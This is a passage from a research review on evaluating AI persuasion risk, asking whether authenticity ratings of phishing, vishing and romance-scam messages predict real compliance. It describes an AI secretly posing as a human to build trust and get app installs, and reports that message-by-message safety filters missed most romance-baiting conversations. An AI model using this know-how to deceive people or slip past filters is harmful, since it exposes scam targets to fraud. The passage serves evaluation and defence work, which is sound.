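About 12 percent of all participants shared personal information, and nearly 5 percent gave the last four digits of their Social Security number. Among those who spoke to the agent, the shares were more than a third and roughly one in seven. Seventeen people called the number in the letter or email themselves, and 12 of them were in the bottom row. Most people in that row did not have dementia. They scored no higher on general trust than the sceptics, but they knew less about scams.

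The task force was made up, so the letters and the agent had no real sender to imitate, and stylistic fidelity can't explain the result. The letters only had to look like government letters in general. Yu and colleagues expect that a real agency's name would have fooled more people, as would the high-pressure tactics of real fraudsters. Both guesses are reasonable, but the experiment used only one version of the contact, so it can't test either. It also can't show how much the official role added, because nobody received the same call from, say, a private company.

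Yu and colleagues put people in the middle row only if they were sceptical and gave nothing away. The bottom row would therefore combine people who doubted the agent but still cooperated with people who never doubted it. It would be useful to know how many were in the first group, because authority and pressure may matter most for people who are unsure.

### Why the results conflict

| Study | Test | Result for authority |
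|---|---|---|
| Wright and colleagues | Phishing messages to over 2,600 people | Least effective technique |
| Halevi and co-authors | Phishing emails in ordinary inboxes | Most effective technique |
| Williams, Hinds and Joinson | Nine emails to about 62,000 employees | More clicks |
| *Spotlight on Phishing* | Long series of emails to employees | Most significant positive influence |
| Oliveira and colleagues | Daily emails to 158 people | Effective in both age groups |
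| Bullée and colleagues | Requests for keys from 118 employees | No significant effect |
| Butavicius and colleagues | Ratings of 12 emails by 121 students | Higher ratings than other techniques, but not significantly higher than none |

Some of this disagreement probably comes from differences in method rather than psychology. Researchers who write only one or two messages per technique are partly comparing the stories in those messages, and they define authority differently. Overall compliance rates also vary widely. *A meta-analysis of field experiments on phishing susceptibility* (Sommestad and Karlzén) found an average of 21 percent across 48 papers, far above Oliveira's 3 percent per email and far below Bullée's 62.5 percent for keys.

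Differences between populations may explain some of the rest. Age is an unlikely explanation, because Oliveira and colleagues found that authority worked on both of their age groups, and Bullée found no effect of age on compliance. *A review of organization-oriented phishing research* cites some companies where older staff were more vulnerable and others where they weren't. Culture is a more likely explanation, because Bullée found that cultural background affected who complied, and people in some workplaces may find it much harder to question a superior. But a difference in overall compliance doesn't show that authority works better on one group than another.

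Pressure could also backfire by making people suspicious. A deadline is one of the cues in the Phish Scale, and security training teaches people to distrust deadlines. The hospital's warnings about passwords fit this explanation, as does the Google DeepMind finding that people changed their beliefs less in conversations where the model appealed to fear. In *Quantifying Persuasion*, Lawall (2025) studied 300 phishing samples and found that scarcity was the most common technique but did not significantly predict whether an attack succeeded, while authority and liking did. Fraudsters may have used scarcity so often that it no longer works, though it may never have worked well. But authority was by far the most common principle in the 74 scenarios that *On the anatomy of social engineering attacks* took from books by people who carry out such attacks, so popularity alone doesn't seem to make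 a technique ineffective.

The third explanation is that authority and pressure work only when they fit the pretext. Butavicius and colleagues' experiment is the best test of it. In it, 121 students rated how safe it was to click the link in genuine emails, generic phishing emails and spear phishing emails. The spear phishing emails differed from genuine university emails only in the link. The researchers calculated how well students could tell each kind of fake from the genuine emails, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

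| | Authority | Scarcity | Social proof | No technique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic phishing | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| Spear phishing | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.67 | 0.59 |

Every persuasion technique made generic phishing emails easier to detect than using no technique, but authority and scarcity made spear phishing emails harder to detect. Butavicius and colleagues suggest that persuasion seems out of place in an email without proper context, which makes the email easier to recognise as fake. They emphasise the danger of authority in spear phishing, but scarcity worked almost as well.

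This pattern could explain why the field results differ, since authority would help in a well-chosen workplace email and hurt in a crude one. It also fits the nurses, who obeyed an order for an unfamiliar drug but mostly refused one that conflicted with what they knew. The evidence is still thin, because each student saw only one email for each combination, and a single odd email could have produced the pattern. The researchers had also told the students to assume that every topic was relevant to them, and the students were only rating links, so they had nothing to lose by clicking.

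### What authority needs from authenticity

Authority can work without close imitation of a genuine sender. Dr Smith and the Retirement Protection Task Force had no originals to copy, and both got people to cooperate. But the target has to believe the sender might be genuine. An employee who is certain that an email isn't from the manager has *p* = 0, and no amount of rank or urgency will make obeying it worthwhile. In that sense authority depends on seeming authentic, and a defender of authenticity scores can fairly say that they capture part of its effect.

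The rating captures *p*, how likely the email seems to be genuine, but leaves out *R*, what the reader stands to lose by refusing. Suppose a panel judges two emails equally likely to be genuine, one in the name of an employee's manager and the other in the name of an unknown supplier. Even if the employee has the same doubts about both, they have more reason to obey the first. Pressure can raise *R* and lower *p* at once, which may be why deadlines help some emails succeed and make others fail. A panel of strangers could notice that a deadline looks suspicious, but they have nobody to disappoint by refusing because the supposed sender isn't their manager.

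## What a relationship adds to a request

A request in a manager's name draws on both the manager's authority and the employee's relationship with them. A friend can't discipline anyone for ignoring an email, so a request in a friend's name better tests what the relationship itself adds. Fraudsters can exploit an existing relationship, as the callers did with Schildhorn and his son, or build a new one, as in romance fraud.

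### Borrowing a friend's name

The best-known experiment on impersonating friends took place at Indiana University in April 2005. For *Social Phishing*, Jagatic, Johnson and colleagues (2005) used public profiles on social networking sites to work out which students were friends. They emailed students aged 18 to 24 in a friend's name, with a link to a page that asked for their university password. The page's web address clearly didn't belong to the university. A comparison group got the same message from an invented person with a university email address.

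Of the 487 students who got an email that appeared to come from a friend, 349 (72 percent) entered a valid password. In the comparison group, 15 of 94 (16 percent) did. Both groups got the same wording, so it can't explain the gap of 56 percentage points. The researchers seem to have used one text for every pair of friends. If so, the emails can't have captured how each friend writes. A panel of strangers rating only the text would have given both versions the same authenticity score.

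Trust in the friend may explain only part of the gap. A message with a link may be normal between friends but odd from a stranger, so the same words may have had better premise alignment when they came from a friend. Students in 2005 may also have been unusually easy to fool with a false name. Many were convinced afterwards that the researchers had broken into their email accounts, because they didn't know how easily anyone can fake a sender. A message can also get such a response without a relationship. Jagatic and colleagues cite an experiment at the West Point military academy in which 80 percent of 400 cadets followed a link about their grades from a colonel who didn't exist, though following a link is a smaller step than entering a password.

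The friend's sex also mattered for men, who entered their password 68 percent of the time when the friend was a woman and 53 percent when the friend was a man. Women entered theirs 76 percent of the time when the friend was a woman and 78 percent when the friend was a man. A message from a friend of either sex should have seemed about equally normal, so the difference among men is harder to explain by premise alignment.

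A programming mistake produced what may be the most useful result on authenticity. In a third version, students were supposed to receive a message that a friend was forwarding from a group of friends. Instead, they received a message that they themselves had supposedly written to somebody else. They were better placed than anyone to know it was fake, yet 139 of 260 (53 percent) entered their password. The mistake probably put some people off, since the correct email from a friend did better. But this version also used a different story and the names of especially well-connected students, so the 19-point drop doesn't measure the effect of the mistake alone.

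Jagatic and colleagues conclude that the social context led people to overlook important clues, such as the web address. Students who entered a password saw a notice telling them that the server was busy and to try again later, and some came back more than 80 times. These repeat visits fit the conclusion, but the success rates combine two decisions, to follow the link and to trust the page. If a friend's name makes people overlook a strange address, then among students who reached the page, a larger share of those whose message carried a friend's name should have entered a password than of the others.

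People sometimes assume they know a sender who is a stranger. Benenson, Gassmann and Landwirth, in *Unpacking Spear Phishing Susceptibility*, sent over 1,200 students a link to party pictures from a person who didn't exist. When asked later why they had clicked, 16 percent said they thought they might know the sender. Among students who received the link by email, 20 percent clicked it, compared with 42.5 percent of those who received it on Facebook. One explanation is that people expect to hear from acquaintances on Facebook, though students may also have read more of their Facebook messages than their email.

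### Writing from a hijacked account

Bethany and colleagues simulated phishing from hijacked accounts, and the supervisor's request stood out even more in how many people entered data than in how many clicked. About 10.9 percent of its recipients entered data on the linked page, compared with 1.1 percent of those who received a job offer from a colleague they didn't know. That gap is tenfold, while the gap in clicks was less than fivefold. Half of the people who clicked on the supervisor's link entered data, compared with fewer than a quarter of those who clicked on the job offer.

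Some of this gap must come from the request. Among recipients who supervised other people, only 3 of 444 clicked on the job offer, presumably because they had little interest in remote work. But 93 of 490 clicked on the email from their own supervisor.

Bethany and colleagues also sent a questionnaire to the 463 people who had entered data, and 34 completed it. On a five-point scale, their agreement averaged 4.77 that the internal address had influenced their trust, 4.51 that they had felt confident about the sender's identity, 4.35 for the email's relevance, and only 3.43 for its urgency. Some had talked to their supervisor about professional development earlier the same day, so an email on the subject seemed to follow up on that conversation. The ranking is only suggestive, because so few people replied and none of them had ignored the emails.

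Real attackers who hijack an email account put little effort into imitating its owner. Bethany and colleagues cite an analysis of 113 million emails from employees of 92 organisations, which identified 154 hijacked accounts that attackers had used for phishing. Only 7 percent of the incidents involved content tailored to the recipient or the organisation, even though the attackers could have read the owner's correspondence. Still, at least 11 percent of the attackers gained control of another account.

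The attackers had to contact many people for each new account they took over. By the same estimate, the median was one new account for every 542 colleagues contacted. This understates their success, because it counts only victims whose accounts then sent out more phishing. But the rate is so far below 72 percent that a genuine address is clearly no substitute for a relationship. About two thirds of the attackers wrote to large parts of the organisation or to outsiders with no close connection to the account's owner.

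People can't check whether an email from a hijacked account is genuine by replying to it, because their question goes to the attacker. Recipients replied to 107 of the hijacked accounts, and the attackers behind 27 of them wrote back with reassurances.

### Building a relationship for the fraud

Romance fraudsters start with no existing relationship to exploit. Whitty built her staged model from interviews with victims. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, describe a similar sequence from the fraudsters' side. Between 2022 and 2025 they interviewed 145 insiders from scam compounds in Southeast Asia. Of these, 115 were low-level workers, mostly survivors of human trafficking, and the others included team leaders, money launderers and AI specialists. They studied the fraud known as pig butchering, which they call romance-baiting because they find the older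 name dehumanising.

They divide it into three stages. In the "hook", workers send out large numbers of opening messages and drop people who seem poor or sceptical. In the "line", they pose as someone successful and attentive, chat with the target every day for weeks or months, and only gradually bring up investments. In the "sinker", a senior fraudster takes over and steers the victim to a fake trading platform. The victim can often withdraw small sums at first, but attempts to withdraw more lead to error messages or demands for fees.

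The long middle stage gives a fraudster time to overcome a refusal. Gressel and colleagues also interviewed five victims, one of whom had told the fraudster that his investments sounded risky and had turned down his offers of help. He praised the victim's caution and apologised for causing any discomfort. Then he asked the victim to help him manage his own account and began to talk about a future together, and the victim gradually gave in.

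In one division in Myanmar with about 300 staff, 87 percent worked on the first two stages. Gressel and colleagues present this as the share for scam labour in general, but it counts staff rather than hours in a single division, and it includes the mass messaging at the start. Even so, the managers could have had everyone send opening messages but evidently thought long conversations paid better.

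The handover before the last stage is a natural test of how much a consistent writing style matters, because a different person starts writing to a victim who has read the persona's messages for weeks. Handovers came up with 127 of the 145 insiders, so changing writers evidently doesn't usually ruin the fraud. Victims may not notice the change, or they may explain it away. The persona can also reduce how convincing the messages have to be. One survivor had played a woman in the beauty industry because most men wouldn't ask for details about her work.

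Workers may also use AI to keep the persona's style consistent. From late 2024 the researchers asked insiders about AI, and all 34 interviewed in this period said they used ChatGPT every day. They routinely used it to translate, draft replies and polish their tone, for example to sound like an upper-class professional. This is good evidence that criminals value authenticity, because managers who care about profit still had workers spend time on polish. It is weaker evidence that polish works, because workers who don't speak the victim's language need the translation whether or not the tone matters.

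### A week of texting

Gressel and colleagues then tested whether an AI could handle the middle stage alone. They recruited volunteers through the first author's university and its networks and told them the study was about how people form relationships online. Each participant texted with two partners for seven days, spending at least 15 minutes a day with each. Participants didn't know that one partner was a person and the other was an AI system, which mainly used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. Both partners followed a plan based on scammers' manuals but kept the conversations platonic. On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app.

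Thirty-two people started the experiment, and the 22 who finished came from 12 countries. The trust scores in the table come from Greenberg's (2026) WIRED report on it, *AI Scammers Are Better at Building Trust Than Humans*.

| | AI partner | Human partner |
|---|---|---|
| Average trust, from 1 to 5 | 3.78 | 3.31 |
| App suggested | Productivity app | Puzzle game |
| Participants who complied | 46% | 18% |

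The difference in trust was statistically significant (*p* = 0.007). It was clearest for emotional trust, such as feeling able to confide in the partner. Participants also rated the AI as more reliable, but that difference could be due to chance.

The result for compliance is less secure. Gressel and colleagues call it significant but report no test. The percentages correspond to about ten people who complied with the AI and four who complied with the human. The same 22 people received both requests, so the comparison depends on those who agreed to only one. If all four who installed the human's app also installed the AI's, six people agreed only to the AI's request. If the partners were equally persuasive, all six would favor the same partner about 3 percent of the time (2 × (1/2)⁶). But if one of the four refused the AI, the split would be seven to one. A split at least that uneven would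 occur by chance about 7 percent of the time, which is above the usual 5 percent threshold.

### Recognising the AI afterwards

The AI sometimes made obvious mistakes while posing as a person, such as forgetting a participant's name or introducing itself a second time. Participants accepted its apologies for being forgetful, much as the Flavins accepted the broken nose. Some briefly suspected that their partner was a machine, usually because it knew so much, but Greenberg reports that only one participant concluded this without help.

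After the week, the researchers told participants that one partner had been an AI, without saying which. Twenty of the 22 identified it. Gressel and colleagues think hindsight bias is the most plausible explanation: once people knew an AI was involved, they reinterpreted oddities they had overlooked or explained away. Gressel told Greenberg that everything likewise seems obvious to scam victims once they know the truth.

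Hindsight can't explain why the answer was right, though it can explain why it seemed obvious. Guessing would have produced about 11 correct answers, and feeling afterwards that they had known all along wouldn't have raised that number. The conversations must therefore have contained clues that people could use once they had a reason to look. Truth-default theory predicts this, with the researchers' announcement as the trigger. But the clues needn't have been mistakes, because the announcement described the AI as "designed to build trust", which suggested that it was the more attentive partner.

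The AI scored very poorly on authenticity. Only 2 of 22 participants, or 9 percent, picked it as the human, whereas GPT-4.5 with a persona was picked as the human in 73 percent of its games in Jones and Bergen's Turing test. The tests aren't equivalent, because these participants could think back on a week of messages rather than five minutes of conversation. But the human partners were far more authentic by this measure, and they still won less trust and less compliance than the AI.

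A fair defense of authenticity scores is that the AI passed for human. Nearly everyone believed for a week that they were texting with two people, and some might have stopped texting if they had known about the AI. One participant who became suspicious asked the AI directly and believed its answer. This fits the two-stage model, in which authenticity only has to be good enough. But the experiment doesn't show that passing for human was necessary, because no group knew about the AI from the start, and people become attached to AI companion apps that they know are artificial.

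### Other reasons for the AI's success

The AI may have won simply by paying more attention. Participants called it a very good listener and "almost addictive", and they typically sent it 70 to 80 percent of their messages. According to Gressel and colleagues, the human partners were university recruits with six hours of training who did the texting as part of their regular work, though Greenberg describes the AI's human rival as an expert in romance scams. The recruits lacked the experience and fear of punishment that workers in a scam compound have, so the experiment doesn't show that AI outperforms real scammers.

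The AI also had a better pretext, because it said it had programmed the productivity app itself. Installing that app was a favour to a friend, while the puzzle game was only a recommendation. The researchers chose different apps because two identical requests might have made participants suspicious. They could have swapped the apps for half of the participants and still avoided identical requests.

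The study's main gap on what a relationship adds is that nobody received the request from a stranger. Volunteers in a university study might install a harmless app on the first day if asked, in which case the week of conversation contributed little. Asking a random half of the participants on the first day would have shown how much the conversation contributed. As in the DeepMind study, participants also had to keep talking, and ten of the 32 who started withdrew, which the researchers attributed to lack of time or interest. Counting all ten as refusals would lower compliance to about 31 percent for the AI and 13 percent for the human.

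Writing like a person may still have helped. The researchers designed the AI to text that way, but they had no plainer version for comparison, so we can't tell whether the style was essential or mattered less than the constant attention. We can't infer much from the debating experiment by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, in which the more human-like AI persuaded less, because facts are probably less important in a friendship than in a debate.

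Installing a free app is also a much smaller step than investing savings, and the researchers don't treat 46 percent as a forecast of how many people would lose money. The low stakes could have made either partner's request easier to grant, so they don't explain the gap between the two partners.

The model is also out of date. Anthropic told Greenberg that it is no longer available and that Claude Opus 5 responded appropriately in 97 percent of simulated romance scams. The researchers replied that those simulations probably include the appeal for money, and that the friendly conversation before it is much less conspicuous. Their own test of three commercial safety filters supports this. GPT-4.1 wrote 250 romance-baiting conversations that stopped before any request for money, and one filter, Llama Guard 3, flagged 2 percent of them, compared with 97.6 percent of tax-scam conversations. Each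 message in a growing friendship can be harmless alone, so rating messages one at a time, for authenticity or for danger, misses the relationship that makes the later request effective.

### Scam networks that use AI

OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a network, probably based in Poipet, Cambodia, whose ChatGPT accounts the company banned. Its members used dating personas to build trust before offering investments in cryptocurrency or gold. They used ChatGPT to create the personas, write and translate messages, and forge documents such as passports. Some users also kept records of workers' debts and disciplinary fines, which are signs of forced labour. OpenAI thinks the network may have been in contact with hundreds of targets, but it couldn't verify how much anyone lost.

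The same network also ran scams that need no relationship, in which some members posed as police officers and told people to pay fines for serious crimes. So even fraudsters with the staff for long conversations don't consider them essential, and may use affection or fear depending on the target.

An earlier report, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), describes another Cambodian network that divided the conversation between AI and people. A chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist greeted Indonesian men who had responded to advertisements for a fake dating agency, and workers using ChatGPT then took over. OpenAI notes that scammers use AI to make messages "less obviously non-native", which improves their stylistic fidelity. But it judges that how a scam reaches its targets contributes significantly to its success, regardless of how much AI the scam uses. The company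 has an interest in that conclusion and admits that its evidence is fragmentary, since it mostly sees what scammers type into its own products.

Those records include failed scams, which victims' accounts leave out. OpenAI's *Romance-baiting scam* (2025), which describes an older case, reports that some targets called out the scam or told the scammer to leave them alone, even though the scammers had used ChatGPT to translate or write messages. Comparing these conversations with the ones that led to talk of payments could show whether the targets who left objected to the language, the story or the request for money.

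## Do authenticity scores predict which models get people to comply?

In the direct test, several AI models write messages for the same task. One group of people judges how genuine the messages seem. Another group receives them without knowing about the test, and the evaluator counts how many comply. If authenticity scores measure the capacity to get people to comply, models with higher scores should generally get more people to comply.

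No published study appears to have tested whether authenticity scores predict which models get people to comply. DisElect scored 13 models for authenticity but did not record how people behaved in response. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) compared each of two models with paid human persuaders, measuring compliance in quizzes with money at stake. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got more compliance than the humans whether it argued for right or wrong answers, while DeepSeek v3 did so only when it argued for wrong ones. A model's rank may therefore depend on whether the task calls for deception, so the test has to use the kind of task that worries the evaluator.

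The comparison also needs enough models to make chance agreement unlikely. If authenticity scores were unrelated to compliance, the two rankings of three models would still match perfectly one time in six. With five models, they would match perfectly or differ only by a swap of two neighbours about 4 percent of the time.

### Suspicion ratings and real clicks

The closest existing test compares emails instead of models. In *The Phishing Email Suspicion Test (PEST)*, Hakim, Ebner and colleagues (2020) had 97 students rate emails from "definitely safe" to "definitely suspicious". These included 84 phishing emails whose click rates Oliveira and colleagues had measured in a 21-day field experiment. The emails that students rated less suspicious tended to have higher click rates (rank correlation −0.22, *p* = 0.048).

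That is a weak relationship, but the click rates were very noisy. Each email went to about 40 people, about 3 percent of whom clicked, so the average email got roughly one click, and 40 of the 84 got none. This much noise pulls a correlation towards zero, so the true one could be a good deal stronger. It could also be negligible, since the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −0.41 to just below zero.

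The students were also judging whole emails, including the story, so the correlation doesn't show what the wording contributed. It doesn't apply directly to comparisons between models either. Averaging over many emails by each model would remove much of the chance variation and might reveal a strong relationship, if the models differed enough in how genuine their emails seemed.

Hakim and colleagues made a "safe" version of each phishing email by correcting its grammar and softening its tone, while keeping the length, topic and supposed sender much the same. Students found the corrected versions less suspicious. But only the originals went to people's inboxes, so nobody knows whether the corrections would have led more people to click.

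### Realism and disclosure on the telephone

One older experiment recorded both realism and behaviour in the same people. In *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks*, Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues (2024) tested ViKing, the automated caller mentioned earlier, which combined GPT-4 Turbo with a commercial synthetic voice. They asked 240 online participants to play the secretary of an invented company and gave them invented secrets to protect. Each participant took three calls. In one of them, ViKing tried to obtain a password, a social security number or the chief executive's direct number, and 124 people (52 percent) gave the information away.

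Participants rated the calls afterwards. We can use the published test statistics to calculate how well each rating separated people who disclosed from people who didn't. The table shows how often a randomly chosen person who disclosed would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen person who didn't, with ties counted as half. A score of 50 percent is no better than chance.

| Rating | Discloser rated higher |
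|---|---|
| Comfort in sharing information | 67% |
| Credibility of the caller | 64% |
| Realism of the voice | 61% |
| How hard the voice was to tell from a human's | 57% |

The rating most like a Turing test was the worst predictor of disclosure, and its result could be due to chance (*p* = 0.052). Voice realism was a better predictor, with a correlation of 0.195. Figueiredo and colleagues infer that more authentic voices can significantly raise success rates.

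The data don't show that authenticity scores predict which models get people to comply, mainly because everyone heard the same system. The experiment compared listeners, so it can't rank systems. Nor does the correlation between realism ratings and disclosure establish that realism made people disclose more. Participants rated the voice after the calls and after learning that the caller was an AI, and someone who has just handed over a password has a reason to call the voice realistic. The ratings also covered all three calls, two of them harmless. Disclosure fell from 77 percent among people who received no warning to 33 percent among those who received the strongest one. If the warnings also made people listen more critically, they could have produced the correlation without realism having any effect.

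Of the participants, 82 percent said they had recognised the AI at once or after a few exchanges. Only 43 didn't say this, so at least 81 of the 124 people who disclosed must have. Hindsight probably inflated the figure, as it may have for the participants who identified Gressel and colleagues' AI afterwards. If the figure is accurate, the AI didn't need to sound human to get people to disclose. People can recognise a machine without suspecting fraud, because real companies use automated callers too. But these participants were guarding invented secrets, and might have been more careful with their own.

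### Ratings from people who said they would click, or did

In surveys, convincingness and compliance tend to rise together. *Engineered Persuasion* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) had GPT-4o write phishing emails for 180 American workers using four levels of detail about their jobs. Average convincingness rose from 56.6 out of 100 at the lowest level of detail to 64.3 at the highest, and the share of emails whose link participants said they would open rose from 31.9 to 43.0 percent. But participants gave both answers about the same email, back to back, and most people would avoid calling an email convincing and then saying they wouldn't open its link. Participants also knew that the emails were simulated.

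The same laboratory's text-message experiment (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2024) hints that topic may affect whether people comply with messages that seem equally human. Volunteers said they would click on 28 percent of GPT-4's messages and 21 percent of the students', a gap that could easily be chance. The topic made a clearer difference. They said they would click on 38 percent of messages about their job, 19 percent of those about a hobby and 17 percent of those about their social media posts. These figures also measure intentions, and the researchers say they haven't validated their method against live behaviour.

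Czybik and colleagues surveyed people about emails they had clicked on, using a link on the page that opened after the click. Only 19 people completed the survey. They rated the generic AI email more plausible than the tailored AI emails (4.75 against 4.09 out of 6), even though the tailored emails had almost three times the click rate. But the generic email's average comes from either two or four people, depending on which of two conflicting tables is correct. A larger survey of this kind still couldn't show whether plausibility is related to compliance, because it would include only people who had clicked. Testing that relationship also requires answers from people who ignored the email.

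### A two-stage model

A simple model shows why authenticity could matter a great deal and still fail to predict which of today's models is most dangerous. Let *a* be the chance that a target does not reject a message as fake, and *b* the chance that someone who has not rejected it complies. Then

compliance = *a* · *b*.

Authenticity mostly affects *a*. The pretext, timing, authority and relationship affect *b*, though they can affect *a* as well. The figures below are invented.

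| Message | *a* | *b* | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clumsy | 20% | 5% | 1.0% |
| Good | 90% | 5% | 4.5% |
| Near-perfect imitation | 99% | 5% | 4.95% |
| Good, with a better pretext | 90% | 12% | 10.8% |

Compliance rises from 1 percent with a clumsy message to 4.5 percent with a good one. A near-perfect message adds less than half a percentage point, since even a flawless imitation could reach only 5 percent. The better pretext more than doubles the good message's rate. Authenticity scores could therefore separate weak models from competent ones but be nearly useless for ranking the competent ones.

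The smaller gain would also be hard to detect. Researchers would need about 35,000 recipients per message for an 80 percent chance of distinguishing a 4.5 percent rate from a 4.95 percent rate, but fewer than 300 to distinguish 4.5 percent from 10.8 percent. So when a field experiment finds no benefit from better wording, there may still be a benefit that was too small to detect, and therefore small compared with the effect of changing the pretext.

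Some authenticity ratings are already at or near the top of their scale. In *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025), people talked with an AI persuader, in some conditions alongside a second AI that it was also trying to convince. On average, the AIs were rated above 4 out of 5 for how natural they sounded in every condition. Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues used AI judges, which marked essentially every AI email as natural language, so this score couldn't rank the models. The models' scores for a credible sender still varied widely. An evaluator who keeps scoring authenticity would learn more from whether a message seems to come from the right sender than from whether it reads naturally.

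### When the two stages affect each other

The multiplication is always correct if *b* is the compliance rate among the people who did not reject that particular message. But the assumption that *b* stays the same when *a* changes may be wrong.

One reason is that a clumsy message screens out wary recipients, as Herley argued about advance-fee emails. Suppose 200 of 1,000 recipients are trusting and 800 are wary, and that among those who accept a message as genuine, 15 percent of the trusting and 1 percent of the wary comply.

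| | Clumsy message | Polished message |
|---|---|---|
| Trusting people who accept it | 180 of 200 | 200 of 200 |
| Wary people who accept it | 240 of 800 | 720 of 800 |
| Share of recipients who accept it (*a*) | 42% | 92% |
| Share of those who then comply (*b*) | 7.0% | 4.0% |
| Compliance | 2.9% | 3.7% |

Polishing the message more than doubles the number of people who accept it but raises compliance by only about a quarter, because most of the additional people who accept it are unlikely to comply. Multiplying the new *a* by the old *b* would have predicted 6.4 percent compliance.

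A feature of a message can also move *a* and *b* in opposite directions. A deadline might lower *a* from 95 to 70 percent because it looks suspicious, and raise *b* from 4 to 10 percent because it leaves no time to think. Compliance would rise from 3.8 to 7 percent while the authenticity score fell. If models differed mainly in how much pressure their messages applied, the score could rank the models that get the most compliance lowest.

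Authenticity scores could also predict compliance, because a more capable model may be better both at imitation and at choosing a pretext. If it raises *a* from 90 to 97 percent and *b* from 3 to 8 percent, compliance almost triples, and authenticity scores will predict the ranking even though the gain in authenticity alone would raise compliance by only 8 percent. An evaluator could use this correlation for rough screening, but it would break down as soon as a developer trained a model to sound less human or a fraudster supplied his own pretext.

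The model also leaves out people who comply with a message they think is fake, such as the man who sent £12 for a prize he didn't expect to receive. The more such people there are, the less an evaluator learns from *a*.

### An experiment that separates the ingredients

A better test would vary wording, pretext, timing, authority and relationship independently, within an organisation's regular phishing exercises:

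- **Wording:** a version with several language errors and a fluent one, with the same facts and request.
- **Pretext:** a story that fits the recipient's job or one that fits somebody else's. Swapping the recipients, so that nurses get the accounts clerks' emails and the clerks get the nurses', would change the fit without changing a word.
- **Timing:** just before a relevant event or months away from it.
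- **Authority:** a supposed sender who is senior to the recipient or of the same rank.
- **Relationship:** a supposed sender who works with the recipient or one the recipient has never met. Crossing this with rank separates the recipient's own manager from a manager in another department.

People whose names appear as senders would have to agree beforehand, and the exercise should avoid distressing stories.

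In *Beyond Detection*, Xu, Zafar and colleagues (2026) show that such a crossed design is practical to build. For each of 20 rental situations, they wrote one legitimate version and four versions with different kinds of fraud, each in three styles ranging from openly suspicious to reassuring. Style and underlying fraud varied independently across the resulting 300 conversations, though AI models, not people, read them.

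The main cost is recipients. To compare click rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ with 80 percent power at the usual 5 percent threshold, each group needs about

*n* = 7.84 · [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

By this calculation, detecting a difference between 4 percent and 6 percent takes about 1,860 people per group. Testing the five factors in separate experiments would take 18,600 people. Crossing them in one experiment would take 3,720, spread over the 32 combinations, because every recipient counts towards all five comparisons. Each version of each factor would still go to 1,860 people.

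Interactions take more people to detect. If authority adds 3 points when the pretext fits and 1 point when it doesn't, detecting that 2-point difference takes four times as many people, or about 15,000. The same number could cover eight models with 1,860 recipients each. The hospital and Walmart exercises both had more than 15,000 recipients, so one large employer could run the whole experiment. With eight models, the rank correlation between authenticity and compliance would have to reach about 0.74 to be statistically significant. The eight should therefore include some old, weak models, or a ceiling effect could hide a real relationship. Each model should also write many emails, so that one unusually good or bad email doesn't decide its rank.

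Two additions would make the results easier to interpret. Each model should choose the pretext for some of its emails, because that choice may be the skill that matters most, and the test excludes it if the researchers dictate every pretext. Another group should get a genuine email from the real sender with the same request. If 6 percent follow the genuine link and 5.4 percent follow the fake one, *a* is roughly 90 percent. With 1,860 people in each group, this estimate would be uncertain by about 24 points either way, but it would measure the first stage without asking anyone to look for fakes.

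Telephone fraud is harder to test this way. The calls are cheap (Figueiredo and colleagues spent about 59 cents on each), but *SCRIPTMIND* (2026), a paper on a scam-detection system, describes experiments with real scam calls as ethically infeasible. Its researchers told participants that the conversation might be fraudulent, which made them more suspicious from the start. An experiment run that way would probably exaggerate how much a flawless voice matters.

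### Cheaper substitutes

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so some researchers have AI models play the victims. *Can We End the Cat-and-Mouse Game?* (2025) cites cost and scale as reasons, and describes earlier work in which GPT-4 imitated how people with different personality traits react to phishing. *The Anatomy of Conversational Scams* (2026) also relies on conversations between models, but acknowledges that they can't fully capture how varied and unpredictable people are.

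The results may also depend on which model plays the victim. Xu and colleagues had five models advise a user during the same rental scams. The smallest, Qwen2.5 7B, never intervened, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 intervened in 96.3 percent of the scams. These models were advisers, but differences this large would be worrying in a simulated victim too. A victim that was simply more gullible might still rank the attackers correctly, but one that reacted differently to wording might not. Llama 3.1 8B intervened in 17.5 percent of scams with neutral wording and 32.5 percent of those with openly suspicious wording. As a victim, it might be swayed by polished wording that a person would never notice.

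Evaluators could check simulated victims against existing field data. For instance, they could show the ten hospital emails to the simulated victims and see whether they click most on the vacation policy and least on the suspended account. A match would be encouraging, provided the models simulating the victims hadn't learned the published results in training.

Having AI judges rate messages takes even less work, because it doesn't require a conversation. But the DeepMind study found that how often a model used manipulative tactics didn't reliably predict how well it manipulated people, which is a reason to be cautious about such ratings. Hakim and colleagues have published their data, so evaluators could check an AI judge against real clicks with little extra work. However, the emails got only about one click each, so the click counts are noisy, and even a perfect judge would seem to predict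 them only moderately well.

A third substitute is to test whether a model can choose a good pretext, for example by having it read a description of a workplace and predict which of several phishing emails got the most clicks there. This targets the stage with more room for improvement, and it seems feasible because the security staff in Rozema and Davis's experiment could roughly predict which emails would get the most clicks. But the right answers for one workplace may be wrong for another, and picking a story from a list is easier than inventing one that fits. One worker surveyed by Francia and colleagues realized an email was fake because it mentioned lesson plans, which that worker never writes.

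Evaluators could also test whether a model can sustain a persona by counting contradictions over a long conversation, but it is unclear how much contradictions matter. In one of the ViKing calls, the bot was supposed to speak to Erika but introduced itself as Erika. This confused the participant, and the attempt failed. Gressel and colleagues' AI made similar slips and still got more compliance than the human partners. A persona test would penalise such mistakes equally in both settings, though people apparently forgive a friend for mistakes that would make them hang up on a stranger.
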